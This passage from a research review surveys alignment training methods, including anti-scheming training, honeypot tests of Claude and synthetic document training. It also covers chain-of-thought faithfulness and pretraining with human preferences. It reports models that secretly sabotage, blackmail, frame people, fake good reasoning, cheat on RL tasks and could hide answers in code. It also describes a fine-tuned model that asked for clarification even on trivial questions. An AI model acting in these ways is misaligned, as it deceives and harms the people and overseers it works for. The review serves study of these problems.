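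The researchers also trained a copy of o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5, then gave it the anti-scheming training. Most of the sabotage stopped, with almost all of the reduction coming during the SFT phase, but further probing still turned up cases. In the discussion of *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming*, Bronson Schoen, one of the researchers, was sceptical that fine-tuning only on examples where the model behaved well for good reasons would have worked better. Schoen thinks it is a mistake to assume that a chain-of-thought contains a single reason for what a model did.

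A model can also learn to imitate safety reasoning without always behaving safely. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained student models of up to 14 billion parameters to imitate the safety reasoning of various teachers. The students learned to reason in this style, but sometimes reasoned at length and still gave an unsafe answer. Internally, the unsafe answers were more like those of the student before this training. When Pathmanathan and Huang generated eight answers to each prompt and kept the one least like the original student's, attacks succeeded about 30 per cent less often on average. An old disposition had survived under the new reasoning, but it may not date from pre-training, because the students had already been through post-training when the experiment began. The result is therefore not clear evidence for teaching values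 earlier.

### Teaching Claude why

Deliberative alignment supplies rules, reasoning and good answers together, so its results don't show how much the reasoning contributes. Kutasov and colleagues came closer to separating their effects. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on honeypots, scenarios that give an AI a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model chose the unethical option 22 per cent of the time.

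They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant met similar temptations and resisted every one. The rate fell only to 15 per cent. For a second dataset, they gave the model that wrote the responses extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to operate transparently, then deleted those instructions before training, much as in deliberative alignment. The assistant still resisted every temptation, but it more often explained why. In one response from the first dataset, it discusses its goals at length and adds that it won't engage in sabotage because that would compromise its integrity. In one from the second, it works through its obligations, notes that changing the performance data would mean falsifying records, and plans to object through proper channels. Training on the second dataset cut the rate to about 3 per cent.

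In the most efficient dataset, users ask for advice about their own dilemmas, and the AI faces no temptations itself. One user runs cybersecurity for a power grid and wonders whether to let automated defences disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, asks what went wrong when an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval while keeping people in charge. In the clinical trial example, this would be like training the model to advise a human statistician who is tempted to keep quiet about fabricated readings, then testing whether the model speaks up when it finds them itself.

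| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptations like those in the test | about 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

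The advice dataset thus worked as well as one 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice dataset also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training against the test itself had generalised less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. These honeypots still leave a lot untested, and a follow-up by Anthropic found concerning behaviour when it tested AI agents in a wider range of simulated workplaces.

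Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but the 19 per cent result makes this less clear. The answers in that version came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so they presumably contained ethical reasons too, yet training on them was hardly better than no added training. That version skipped the step in which a fresh copy of Claude reads each answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites it to fit more closely. The benefit of this step may come from the quality of the reasons, or from agreement with the constitution in other respects. To isolate the effect of the reasons, an experimenter would need equally careful answers with the explanations removed.

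The "reasoning" in these fine-tuning datasets is the explanation that the assistant gives the user, since extended thinking, the private chain-of-thought before an answer, was turned off. After training on the advice data, the model wrote long deliberations in the blackmail test, and in one of them it rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles. But Kutasov and colleagues don't report editing those deliberations to see whether the action changed. Their experiments show better behaviour and better-sounding explanations, but a model that would have behaved well whatever it wrote would produce the same results.

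### Documents for a finished base model

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 resorted to blackmail because its safety training didn't cover agentic work, so it relied on what it had learned about AI characters in pre-training, much of it from science fiction. Part of their evidence is that Sonnet 4 sabotaged research considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They therefore tried to change this picture of AI with synthetic document training. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about its constitution, along with stories about AIs that live up to it. The stories, none of which is specifically about blackmail, describe a character's reasons as well as its actions, and many show it setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation.

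The best mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. More text kept helping, up to the largest corpus tested, about 350 million tokens. Documents also taught the constitution better than the same content rewritten as chat. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas chat mostly teaches them how to use facts they already have. In a smaller model, the gains persisted after a round of RL.

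The method uses the same format as pre-training, including its next-token loss, but Anthropic applied it to a base model that had already finished pre-training. Advocates of early training can argue that it worked by changing what the base model expects of an AI, which they always thought was the problem, while advocates of later training can argue that a few hundred million tokens were enough, without repeating pre-training.

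After training on the documents, the models still gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model has not fully adopted the Claude persona. A model can apparently learn a good deal about an admirable character while still treating it partly as someone else. The gap remained when they added high-quality chat examples, and it was present even in Claude Opus 4.5.

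Other developers have had less success with training on documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the stories and articles that Tice and colleagues had used in mid-training. One version was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, another on documents about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training in mathematics, coding and question answering. Afterward, the versions still differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but the differences mostly disappeared in realistic chat and agentic tests, where the version trained on bad examples sometimes behaved best.

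The experiments differ in two important ways, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic's documents explain one character's values at length, while OpenAI's show assorted AIs choosing between a good and a bad action. Anthropic's RL also rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Anthropic therefore showed that the gains survive RL that rewards similar behaviour. It is harder to say whether they survive RL that rewards something else, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

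Google adapted Anthropic's recipe for Gemini 3 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that chat fine-tuning worked well. Training on synthetic documents also helped on most tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, many of which damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Chat data caused problems too. Examples meant to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague taught it to ask every time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

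Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show how little later training it takes to override the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a fair-allocation charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples instead favoured a cheaper crew over the charter's choice, that figure fell to 13 per cent. Persona selection predicts something like this, because the ambiguous examples fit both motives equally well and only the 164 are evidence for one over the other.

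In conversation, the model that now favored low prices still endorsed the charter about as often as before. In a related experiment with RL, a model often used ideas from the charter in its reasoning, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues aren't sure whether it was ignoring the rules or had forgotten some of them. What a model says about its values, in conversation or in its reasoning, doesn't reliably predict what it will do. A small amount of late data had an enormous effect, which suggests that late training could also help correct a model, provided that nothing in the rest of post-training works against the correction.

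### Rewarding the motives a model narrates

Some writers on alignment think that when late training rewards an action, it can also strengthen the motives behind it, especially those the model states. Their main example is Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model that often wrote about its love for humanity and, when someone pressed it into harmful work, about hating what it was doing. They suggest that these statements led to better actions, and that training strengthened the model's good motives by rewarding the statements and actions together.

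The mathematics of RL gives this thesis some support, with a condition attached. Suppose that a model receives prompt $x$, narrates its motives in text $z$, takes action $a$ and gets reward $R$. In the simplest form of RL, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(z \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a \mid x, z)\big]$$

The first term changes how likely the model is to write that narration, and the second how likely it is to take the action afterwards. If an agent writes that it cares about patients and then reports the fabricated data, a reward for reporting strengthens both. But suppose that the narration has no influence on the action, and that the reward depends only on the action. Kind narrations then earn no more reward than cynical ones, and the first term averages out to zero. So this route works only if the stated motives already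 affect what the model does. (Developers can also train for such a connection directly, as *Self-CTRL* (2026) does by rewarding a match between a model's explanations and its behaviour.)

Motives could also grow stronger without that connection, because the same parameters produce many kinds of text. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to express nineteenth-century views about women. In an Anthropic experiment, models that learned to cheat on RL tasks also started to misbehave elsewhere. This wider misbehaviour was nearly 50 per cent worse when the instructions forbade cheating, and fell by roughly 70 per cent or more when they encouraged it. As with the insecure code, the models learned different things from similar actions, depending on the motive those actions implied.

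Training might instead strengthen a performance of virtue. If the judge can see the narration and likes noble sentiments, $R$ depends on $z$ directly, and the first term rewards whatever pleases the judge, even if it has no effect on the action. One version of GPT-4.1 suggests what this might produce. Fine-tuned to have a good character, it treated a request for help with cheating on a test as a grave moral crisis. A model that has read a great deal of human writing can probably recognise such a passage as posturing, so training on it might strengthen the persona of someone who postures. Supporters of the thesis accept this, and say that narrated virtue helps only when it reads as sincere to the model itself. Google DeepMind ran into a version of this problem, and told the model that refined its training examples to avoid performative answers.

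The results in *Teaching Claude Why* fit the thesis, since training on responses that took the same action but gave fuller reasons produced much better behaviour. They would also fit a model that had learned to act conscientiously whenever it notices an ethical dilemma, because a honeypot makes the dilemma obvious. The two explanations lead to different predictions when the problem is easy to miss, such as when an agent would have to find forty repeated blood-pressure readings in a large spreadsheet that nobody had asked it to check.

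One proposed remedy is for developers to run candidate training examples through the base model, check its internal activity for signs that it represents the writer as deceptive or putting on an act, and drop the examples that produce them. This is still only a proposal, and it could fail if developers keep adjusting the system that writes the examples until its output passes. The examples might then be insincere in ways the developers' tools can't detect.

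## The view that the training objective matters more than the stage

The arguments for early and for late training both leave out the possibility that a model learns to write good thoughts without acting on them. A third view, which starts from this possibility, holds that a model comes to rely on its written thoughts only if doing so lowers its loss or raises its reward during training, and that this is equally true at every stage.

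### Writing thoughts and using them

Training on text with inserted thoughts can teach a model two separate skills. The first is writing a plausible thought at a plausible point. *Thinking Mid-training*, which combines annotated text with RL, has a supervised phase that teaches a model "when and what to think". The second skill is using the thought, so that a different thought would lead to a different continuation. The loss has a separate term for each skill, as in Westerberg's objective, so a model can learn to write thoughts well without learning to use them.

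Whether next-token prediction rewards the second skill depends on where the thoughts came from. The derivation that follows is this report's own analysis and needs only the rules of probability. Let $c$ be the text so far, $t$ an inserted thought and $x$ the continuation. Suppose that a human author wrote $x$ years ago, and that an annotator, usually a language model, has now written $t$ after reading $c$ but not $x$. The thought can't have influenced the author, and the continuation can't have influenced the annotator. Given $c$, the two are therefore independent:

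$$P(x, t \mid c) = P(x \mid c)\,P(t \mid c), \quad \text{so} \quad P(x \mid c, t) = P(x \mid c)$$

The lowest achievable loss on $x$ is the same with the thought $t$ as without it. An ideal predictor learns to write $t$ because $t$ is in the corpus, but learns to ignore it when predicting $x$.

In Westerberg's passage about a 23 per cent reduction in symptoms, the inserted thought is a suspicion that the result is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a passage with the same wording continues with a caveat 60 per cent of the time, and the annotator independently writes the suspicion 70 per cent of the time. Both then happen in 42 per cent of cases, so the share of cases with the suspicion that also have a caveat is 42/70, which is still 60 per cent. Across a whole corpus, suspicious thoughts come before caveats more often than other thoughts do, but only because the same wording leads to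 both, and the model already has that wording in its input.

The training stage appears nowhere in this argument, which applies equally to a fine-tuning set with thoughts inserted in the same way. (It does assume that the annotator knows nothing about $x$ from elsewhere. A language model that met *Metamorphosis* in its own training may remember what comes next.)

### What a weaker model gains

Real models are not ideal predictors, and $t$ may contain an inference that the model could not have made by itself. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. They fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an agent is able to run, and write $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ for the lowest average loss that any of them can achieve on $Y$ given $X$. In these terms, the value of a thought is

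$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(x \mid c) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(x \mid c, t)$$

By the derivation above, this is zero if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, but it can be positive if $\mathcal{V}$ is limited, even though the annotator worked out $t$ from $c$ alone. Xu and colleagues compare an encrypted message with its plain text. The two are equally informative to someone with unlimited computation, but anyone with ordinary abilities learns far more from the plain text. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, likewise argue that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which learned superhuman play from the rules of a game without human data.

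Some proposals for adding thoughts to a corpus depend on this effect. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding them because some tokens are hard for a model of a given size to learn when the reasoning behind a single token is long and complex. This rationale makes sense for the last line of a calculation but is much less convincing for moral commentary. A model halfway through a swindler's letter already has enough text to identify the fraud, and a note condemning it won't help the model predict the next lie. Value-laden thoughts, such as the first-person reflections that Minder and colleagues added, are probably among the least useful for prediction.

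A model can also stop relying on its written reasoning as it trains. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained very small networks from scratch on calculations with one written step, such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. (The arithmetic wraps round at 97, so −1 becomes 96.) They randomly corrupted some numbers in the problems and steps but kept the original answers. After training, they replaced the intermediate result, such as the 18 above, with a random number and checked whether the network's answer changed.

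With clean data, a network relied on the step even though it could have achieved a perfect score by working from the problem alone. The experimenters attribute this to a bias towards simple rules, since working from the step takes one operation and working from the problem takes two. Independence therefore removes the reward for using a thought, but a model may still use one when doing so carries no penalty. The network still relied on the steps when they contained a little noise, but its reliance fell sharply once the noise passed a threshold. That threshold was higher for harder problems, which had three operations instead of two.

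In one run, errors affected 10 per cent of the steps but only 1 per cent of the problems. The network at first relied on the step, then became almost completely uncertain whenever the step and the problem disagreed, and finally skipped the step. The experiment is very different from a language model reading prose, but it counts against the idea that whatever a model learns first is hardest to remove, since more training on the same data removed the network's early reliance on the step.

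### When the annotator has read ahead

An annotator that sees $x$ can write thoughts that help even an ideal predictor. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the text on both sides of a gap and asked it to fill in the background knowledge and reasoning behind the second part. They continued pre-training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages with these thoughts included. It scored 25 per cent on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 6 per cent for a model trained repeatedly on the same pages without the thoughts.

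Some of that gain did not come from using a thought to predict the text beside it. When Ruan and colleagues mixed the thoughts with unrelated text instead, the model still scored 22 per cent on MATH. On GSM8K, which has simpler word problems, the same change cut the score from 34 to 20 per cent, so pairing each thought with its related text mattered more there.

An annotator who reads ahead can leak the answer into the thought. Suppose the annotator has seen that the placebo group improved by 15 per cent, and writes that it probably improved by about 15 per cent. The next sentence becomes trivial to predict, and the model learns to rely on its thoughts. When the model later writes its own thoughts, it cannot read ahead, but it has learned to state figures it has no way of knowing and to rely on them.

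Leaks don't make the corpus any easier to predict overall. Writing $H$ for the lowest average loss of an ideal predictor, the chain rule gives

$$H(t \mid c) + H(x \mid c, t) = H(x \mid c) + H(t \mid c, x) \ge H(x \mid c)$$

The left side is the loss on the thought plus the loss on the continuation. A leak lowers the second loss but raises the first, because a thought that reveals $x$ is at least as hard to predict as $x$ was.

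In a later part of their method, Ruan and colleagues use this cost to choose between thoughts. The model looks at $x$ and proposes several candidates, each with probability $q(t \mid c, x)$. The method then picks one at random, with weights

$$w = \frac{P(t \mid c)\,P(x \mid c, t)}{q(t \mid c, x)}$$

The numerator is larger for thoughts that help to predict $x$ and that the model might plausibly have had without seeing $x$. A leaked figure helps to predict $x$, but the model would be unlikely to produce it without seeing $x$, so the weights discourage leaks without ruling them out. Another solution is to have the model write each thought from $c$ alone and reward it for how much more likely the thought makes $x$.

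### Making the thought a bottleneck

As long as $c$ stays in view, a model can always ignore the thought. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, take $c$ away. They originally called the idea Markovian agents, after the mathematical term for a process whose next step depends only on its current state. The model reads a question and writes a chain-of-thought of limited length. It then has to answer with the question deleted. The reward is

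$$R = \ln P_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{CoT}) - \ln P_0(\text{answer} \mid \text{CoT}_0)$$

where $P_0$ is an unmodified copy of the model and $\text{CoT}_0$ is the reasoning that this copy writes. In the notation of the derivation, $P(x \mid t)$ has replaced $P(x \mid c, t)$. Anything in the question that matters for the answer now has to pass through the thought, and leaving it out lowers the reward.

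The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. Across five sets of problems, the trained models averaged 67 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for models that could still see the question and 19 per cent before training. The gap was largest on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge and reasoning, where the trained models scored 56 per cent and those that could see the question scored 69 per cent. Viteri and colleagues also applied the method to Wikipedia articles. The model read 200 tokens, wrote 50 tokens of reasoning and predicted the next 100 tokens from that reasoning alone. They started with finished models, but the Wikipedia version needs only ordinary text, so a developer could in principle use it during pre-training.

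When Viteri and colleagues corrupted the reasoning, their models, which had to answer without the question, lost about 9 percentage points more accuracy on average than models that had the question. They interpret this as a sign of stronger causal reliance on the reasoning, but it is partly a result of the setup, because a model without the question has only the reasoning to use. An experimenter could test whether the training created a lasting reliance on the reasoning by giving the question back and then corrupting the reasoning.

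The current version of the work claims that the reasoning is informative, but explicitly does not claim that it is fully faithful. A model could still work out the answer while reading the question, then write reasoning to fit. It could also hide the answer in a private code, but this seems unlikely because the trained reasoning was also useful to other models, including the much weaker GPT-2.

The method has a further limit for values, because the bottleneck controls what the answer can take from the prompt but not what it takes from the model's parameters. Suppose the agent preparing the clinical trial report had to act from its written reasoning alone. Friday's deadline could then influence the decision only if the reasoning conveyed it in some form. But a general reluctance to cause trouble, stored in the parameters during training, could still make the agent keep quiet without appearing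 in the text.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Barez and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Most of their case concerns sufficiency. A language model does many things in parallel, but text presents one step at a time, so a written account can follow at most one of several routes to an answer. The routes may also be redundant. A model asked for the square root of 144 might recall the answer, calculate it and match it to similar problems all at once. It would then still answer 12 if an experimenter deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its written reasoning.

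A model also may not be able to describe how it reached an answer. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined something like a lookup table with a calculation, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school. Researchers don't need written reasoning to look for the causes of a model's answers in its internal activity, although Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the current tools require a lot of resources and are hard to interpret.

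They would still value reasoning that affects the answer but leaves out other causes, because it provides partial transparency. A perfect bottleneck would therefore achieve only part of what they want. They also see no evidence that training for better task performance encourages more faithful explanations, which fits the view that faithfulness needs its own objective.

### When the model needs its steps

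A model can solve the square root and the sum without writing anything down. But a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete before producing the next token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it continue from there. If a task needs more steps than fit into a single pass, the model has to rely on its text, whether or not anyone trained it to be faithful.

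Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested this on 25 open models. Each problem starts with four letters in four boxes and lists between 2 and 24 swaps. Without written steps, the models capable of the task were right 4.1 per cent of the time on problems with four or more swaps, compared with 4.2 per cent for guessing. With written steps, the largest model was almost always right, even after 24 swaps. Xin then replaced one line of the working with a wrong but possible arrangement. The smallest post-trained Qwen3 model carried the error through to its answer 18 per cent of the time, and the largest did so 99.6 per cent of the time.

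Xin also compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training. In models with at least 4 billion parameters, the rates differed by less than 3 percentage points when Xin counted only problems where the model's own working was correct up to the edit. The larger models therefore already relied on their steps before post-training when the task required it, although the base models' prompts included three worked examples in the same format.

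This is strong evidence for tasks that require written steps, but fewer tasks require them as models improve. On problems with only two swaps, accuracy without written steps rose from 9 per cent in the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58 per cent in the largest. Many decisions that involve values also take very little calculation. The agent in the clinical trial may need pages of working to find forty repeated readings in a large spreadsheet, and that working will probably be faithful. But it may then decide whether to tell the regulator without any written reasoning.

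Defenders of written reasoning can also point out that habits persist even when training doesn't directly reward them. RL that rewards only correct answers doesn't encourage good grammar in the reasoning, yet many models reason in grammatical sentences because they learned to write from human text. Reliance on reasoning might carry over in the same way. The independence argument doesn't rule this out, since it covers only thoughts that an annotator inserted afterwards. In a proof or a worked solution, the author wrote the reasoning first and continued from it, so the reasoning helps to predict what comes next. Ordinary pre-training therefore already rewards using some written thoughts, and the third view is too strong if it implies that only a special objective can do so. But people also write justifications for decisions they have already made, and a model can learn that habit from the same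 corpus.

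## Pre-training with human preferences

Ordinary next-token training teaches a model to predict insults and apologies alike. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, February 2023) started the effort to change this. It automatically scored every sentence of a pre-training corpus and used the scores to influence what a model learned from it. The experiment is now dated, and its models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2 and far too small for a useful assistant. But its best method reappears in later work, and it directly compared using the scores early in training with using them late.

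### Scoring the text

The method needs a reward function $R$ that gives each segment of text (a sentence, or a line of code) a number, with higher numbers for better text. Korbak and colleagues used three:

- For toxicity, a classifier estimates the probability that a sentence is rude or abusive, and $R$ is minus that probability.
- For personal information, a detector looks for names, email addresses, phone numbers and the like, and $R$ is minus the number it finds per character.
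- For code style, a program checks Python code against PEP 8, the language's style guide, and $R$ is minus the number of violations per character.

"Human preferences" is a generous name for this. Only the toxicity classifier learned mainly from human judgements, while the style checker just applies rules.

For each task, the researchers trained models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The first two tasks used text from the Pile, a public collection, and the third used 1.5 million Python files.

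### Five ways to use a score

The model gives token $j$ of segment $i$ probability $p_{ij}$, so the log-probability of the whole segment, given everything before it, is $\ell_i = \sum_j \log p_{ij}$. Ordinary training maximises $\sum_i \ell_i$, which is the same as minimising the usual loss. Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary training with five alternatives, most of which use a threshold $t$ to separate good text from bad.

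- Filtering maximises the same sum, but only over documents whose average score is above $t$. The model sees the remaining documents several times, so that it still trains on the full number of tokens.
- Conditional training puts a marker $c^i$ in front of each segment $x^i$, "good" if $R(x^i) \ge t$ and "bad" otherwise. It then maximises $\log P_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots)$.
- Unlikelihood training makes good segments more probable and the tokens of bad ones less probable. It maximises $\sum_{R(x^i) > t} \ell_i + \alpha \sum_{R(x^i) \le t} \sum_j \log(1 - p_{ij})$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second part.
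- Reward-weighted regression keeps every segment but gives better ones more weight. It maximises $\sum_i e^{R(x^i)/\beta}\, \ell_i$, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the weights more unequal.
- Advantage-weighted regression compares each score with what the model expected. The model makes a running estimate $V_{ij}$ of the segment's score, and the advantage is $A_{ij} = R(x^i) - V_{ij}$. Training maximises $\alpha \sum_{i,j} e^{A_{ij}/\beta} \log p_{ij} - (1-\alpha) \sum_{i,j} (V_{ij} - R(x^i))^2$, where the second part improves the estimates.

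### Conditional training on two sentences

Suppose a document reads: "The new neighbours came round for tea. They are worthless idiots." The classifier passes the first sentence and fails the second. Writing $g$ and $b$ for the two markers, the model trains on the sequence $g, x^1, b, x^2$, and the objective becomes

$$\log P(g) + \log P(x^1 \mid g) + \log P(b \mid g, x^1) + \log P(x^2 \mid g, x^1, b)$$

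The third term teaches the model to predict when something bad is coming. The last term teaches it the insult, as ordinary training would, but with the bad marker right before the insult.

Suppose that one in ten documents that start with this visit for tea go on to an insult. An ordinary model learns to insult the neighbours 10 per cent of the time. The conditional model learns to write the bad marker followed by an insult 10 per cent of the time, and the good marker followed by something civil the rest of the time. When generating text, the developer supplies the good marker at the start and sets the probability of the bad one to zero. This makes an insult less likely, because the model has learned that insults usually follow the bad marker.

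In the code experiments, the model could write a new good marker before each line, and a script deleted these markers afterwards. In the other two sets of experiments, Korbak and colleagues prevented the model from writing either marker after the initial good one, so that single marker had to influence all the text that followed.

In a doctoral thesis, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes this as conditioning on evidence about what people prefer:

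$$P(x \mid g) \propto P(x)\,P(g \mid x)$$

The model still imitates the internet, but only the part of it that would have earned the good marker.

The classifier reads each sentence before choosing its marker, so the marker helps even an ideal predictor, which a thought from an annotator who hasn't read ahead would not do. Reading ahead does no harm here, because the developer chooses the marker when the model generates text.

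The model has learned what counts as civil, but whether it writes civilly depends on the marker it is given, so anyone who can supply the bad marker will still get insults.

### What the scores and benchmarks showed

Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and scored them with the tools they had used to score the training data. Conditional training cut average toxicity from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering came first or second on every task and beat conditional training on code style. But on the personal information and code tasks, filtering produced the models furthest from GPT-3, which they used as a benchmark of general ability. Unlikelihood training worked well only for toxicity.

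The two regression methods made little difference to the scores. For reward-weighted regression on toxicity, this may be because the weights varied too little. Toxicity scores lie between −1 and 0, and $\beta$ was 1, so the weights lie between $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and 1, and even the most toxic sentence in the corpus counted more than a third as much as a harmless one.

To measure any loss of capability, they fine-tuned the models on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. An untrained network of the same size averages 53.4 on these tasks.

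| Pre-training objective | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training thus had almost no downside here, but it did worse than the ordinary model on programming problems. Filtering was the only method that closed the gap there, and it did so on only one of the two measures.

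They also tested the models with adversarial prompts written by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, to draw out insults, personal details or badly styled code. InstructGPT's more successful prompts were used as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, the conditional models' average scores on toxicity and personal information were up to ten times better than the ordinary models'. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model.

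For personal information, though, the conditional model did worse on the single worst prompt, a numbered list of email addresses that the model continued. A strong pattern in the prompt can evidently outweigh the marker. Every model's scores were also still getting worse after ten rounds, so none of these objectives made a model safe against a persistent attacker.

### Feedback from the start or only at the end

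In the experiment most relevant to timing, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that were half or nine-tenths of the way through pre-training and used feedback only for the remaining 1.66 billion or 330 million tokens. Models that had feedback throughout always scored better. The model with feedback from the start produced 0.0013 detected items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 for the model with feedback for the last half of training and 0.0023 for the model with feedback for the last tenth.

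The paper's accompanying post, also called *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, suggests a "Fresh Start Hypothesis", that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, but acknowledges having no strong evidence for it. The hypothesis also doesn't quite fit the paper's best method, conditional training, because a conditional model does learn the bad behaviour, though it mostly avoids learning to produce it without a bad marker.

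A simpler explanation is also possible, because the experiment changed the amount of feedback along with its timing. The early models had two or ten times as much scored text as the late ones, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is closely tied to the quantity of feedback. The late conditional models also had to learn two unfamiliar markers, which made them noticeably worse for about the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter run.

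The late models used the same five objectives as the early ones, so the experiments also didn't compare early feedback with modern post-training. Korbak and colleagues tried RL but left it out because its results weren't competitive. In their post, they expect RL to need less data than their method to produce an assistant like ChatGPT. In the thesis, Korbak cautiously concludes that feedback from the start "tends to be more effective" than feedback only during supervised fine-tuning, which seems about right for these tasks.

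### Why label bad text instead of removing it

Bad text can be filtered out of pre-training data, but strict filters delete a great deal. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) removed documents from C4, a large web corpus, if their toxicity score exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 left 85 per cent of the documents, 0.1 left 57 per cent, and 0.05 left 22 per cent. A document with one bad sentence may also contain fifty useful ones, and labelling individual sentences lets the model learn from the whole document.

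A model trained on filtered data also has little training in handling bad text, which will still appear in users' prompts. In a corpus with labelled sentences, some documents turn from bad to good, so the training data includes examples of good text following bad text.

Some evidence for labelling comes from a parallel experiment at Nvidia, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, put sentences such as "This is a non-toxic post" in front of about a third of their training samples. They then measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. Labels reduced this by 61 per cent and filtering by 17 per cent. The labelled model was also slightly better at recognising offensive text. But most of the reduction in toxicity depended on putting the non-toxic label in front of the prompt,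 so here too the model had mainly learned to be civil on request. (Google reported using similar markers for its PaLM 2 model, although *Dolma* (2024) notes that it didn't give enough detail for anyone to reproduce the method.)

Toxic text may be useful even without labels. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. With 10 per cent from 4chan, the base model's toxicity score was 49.5 out of 100, compared with 41.4 for the model trained only on clean text. After preference optimisation, the 4chan model scored 27.5 and the clean-text model 38.9. The 4chan model was also less toxic after supervised fine-tuning, but by less than two points.

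Their explanation is that a model trained on few examples of toxicity represents it internally in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so later training can't easily suppress toxicity without disturbing those concepts. In support, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on 4chan.

Labelling is not right for every kind of text. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, filtering did nearly as well as conditional training on toxicity and better on code style. Labelling a recipe for a nerve agent also would not stop a model from learning how to make one. Labels make more sense for behaviour that a model needs to recognise in order to avoid.

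### Safety Pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied several of these ideas at a much larger scale, with 1.7-billion-parameter models called SafeLM and a corpus of 600 billion tokens. They first rated web text for harm from 0 to 5, using the higher of the ratings from a language model and a small classifier. Automatic ratings can be badly wrong. One model they tried gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and "potential radiation exposure".

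What happened to a text depended on its rating:

1. Text rated 0 stayed as it was.
2. For text rated 1 to 3, a language model wrote safer versions that kept the information and added context. A web page with a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewritten texts came to more than 100 billion tokens.
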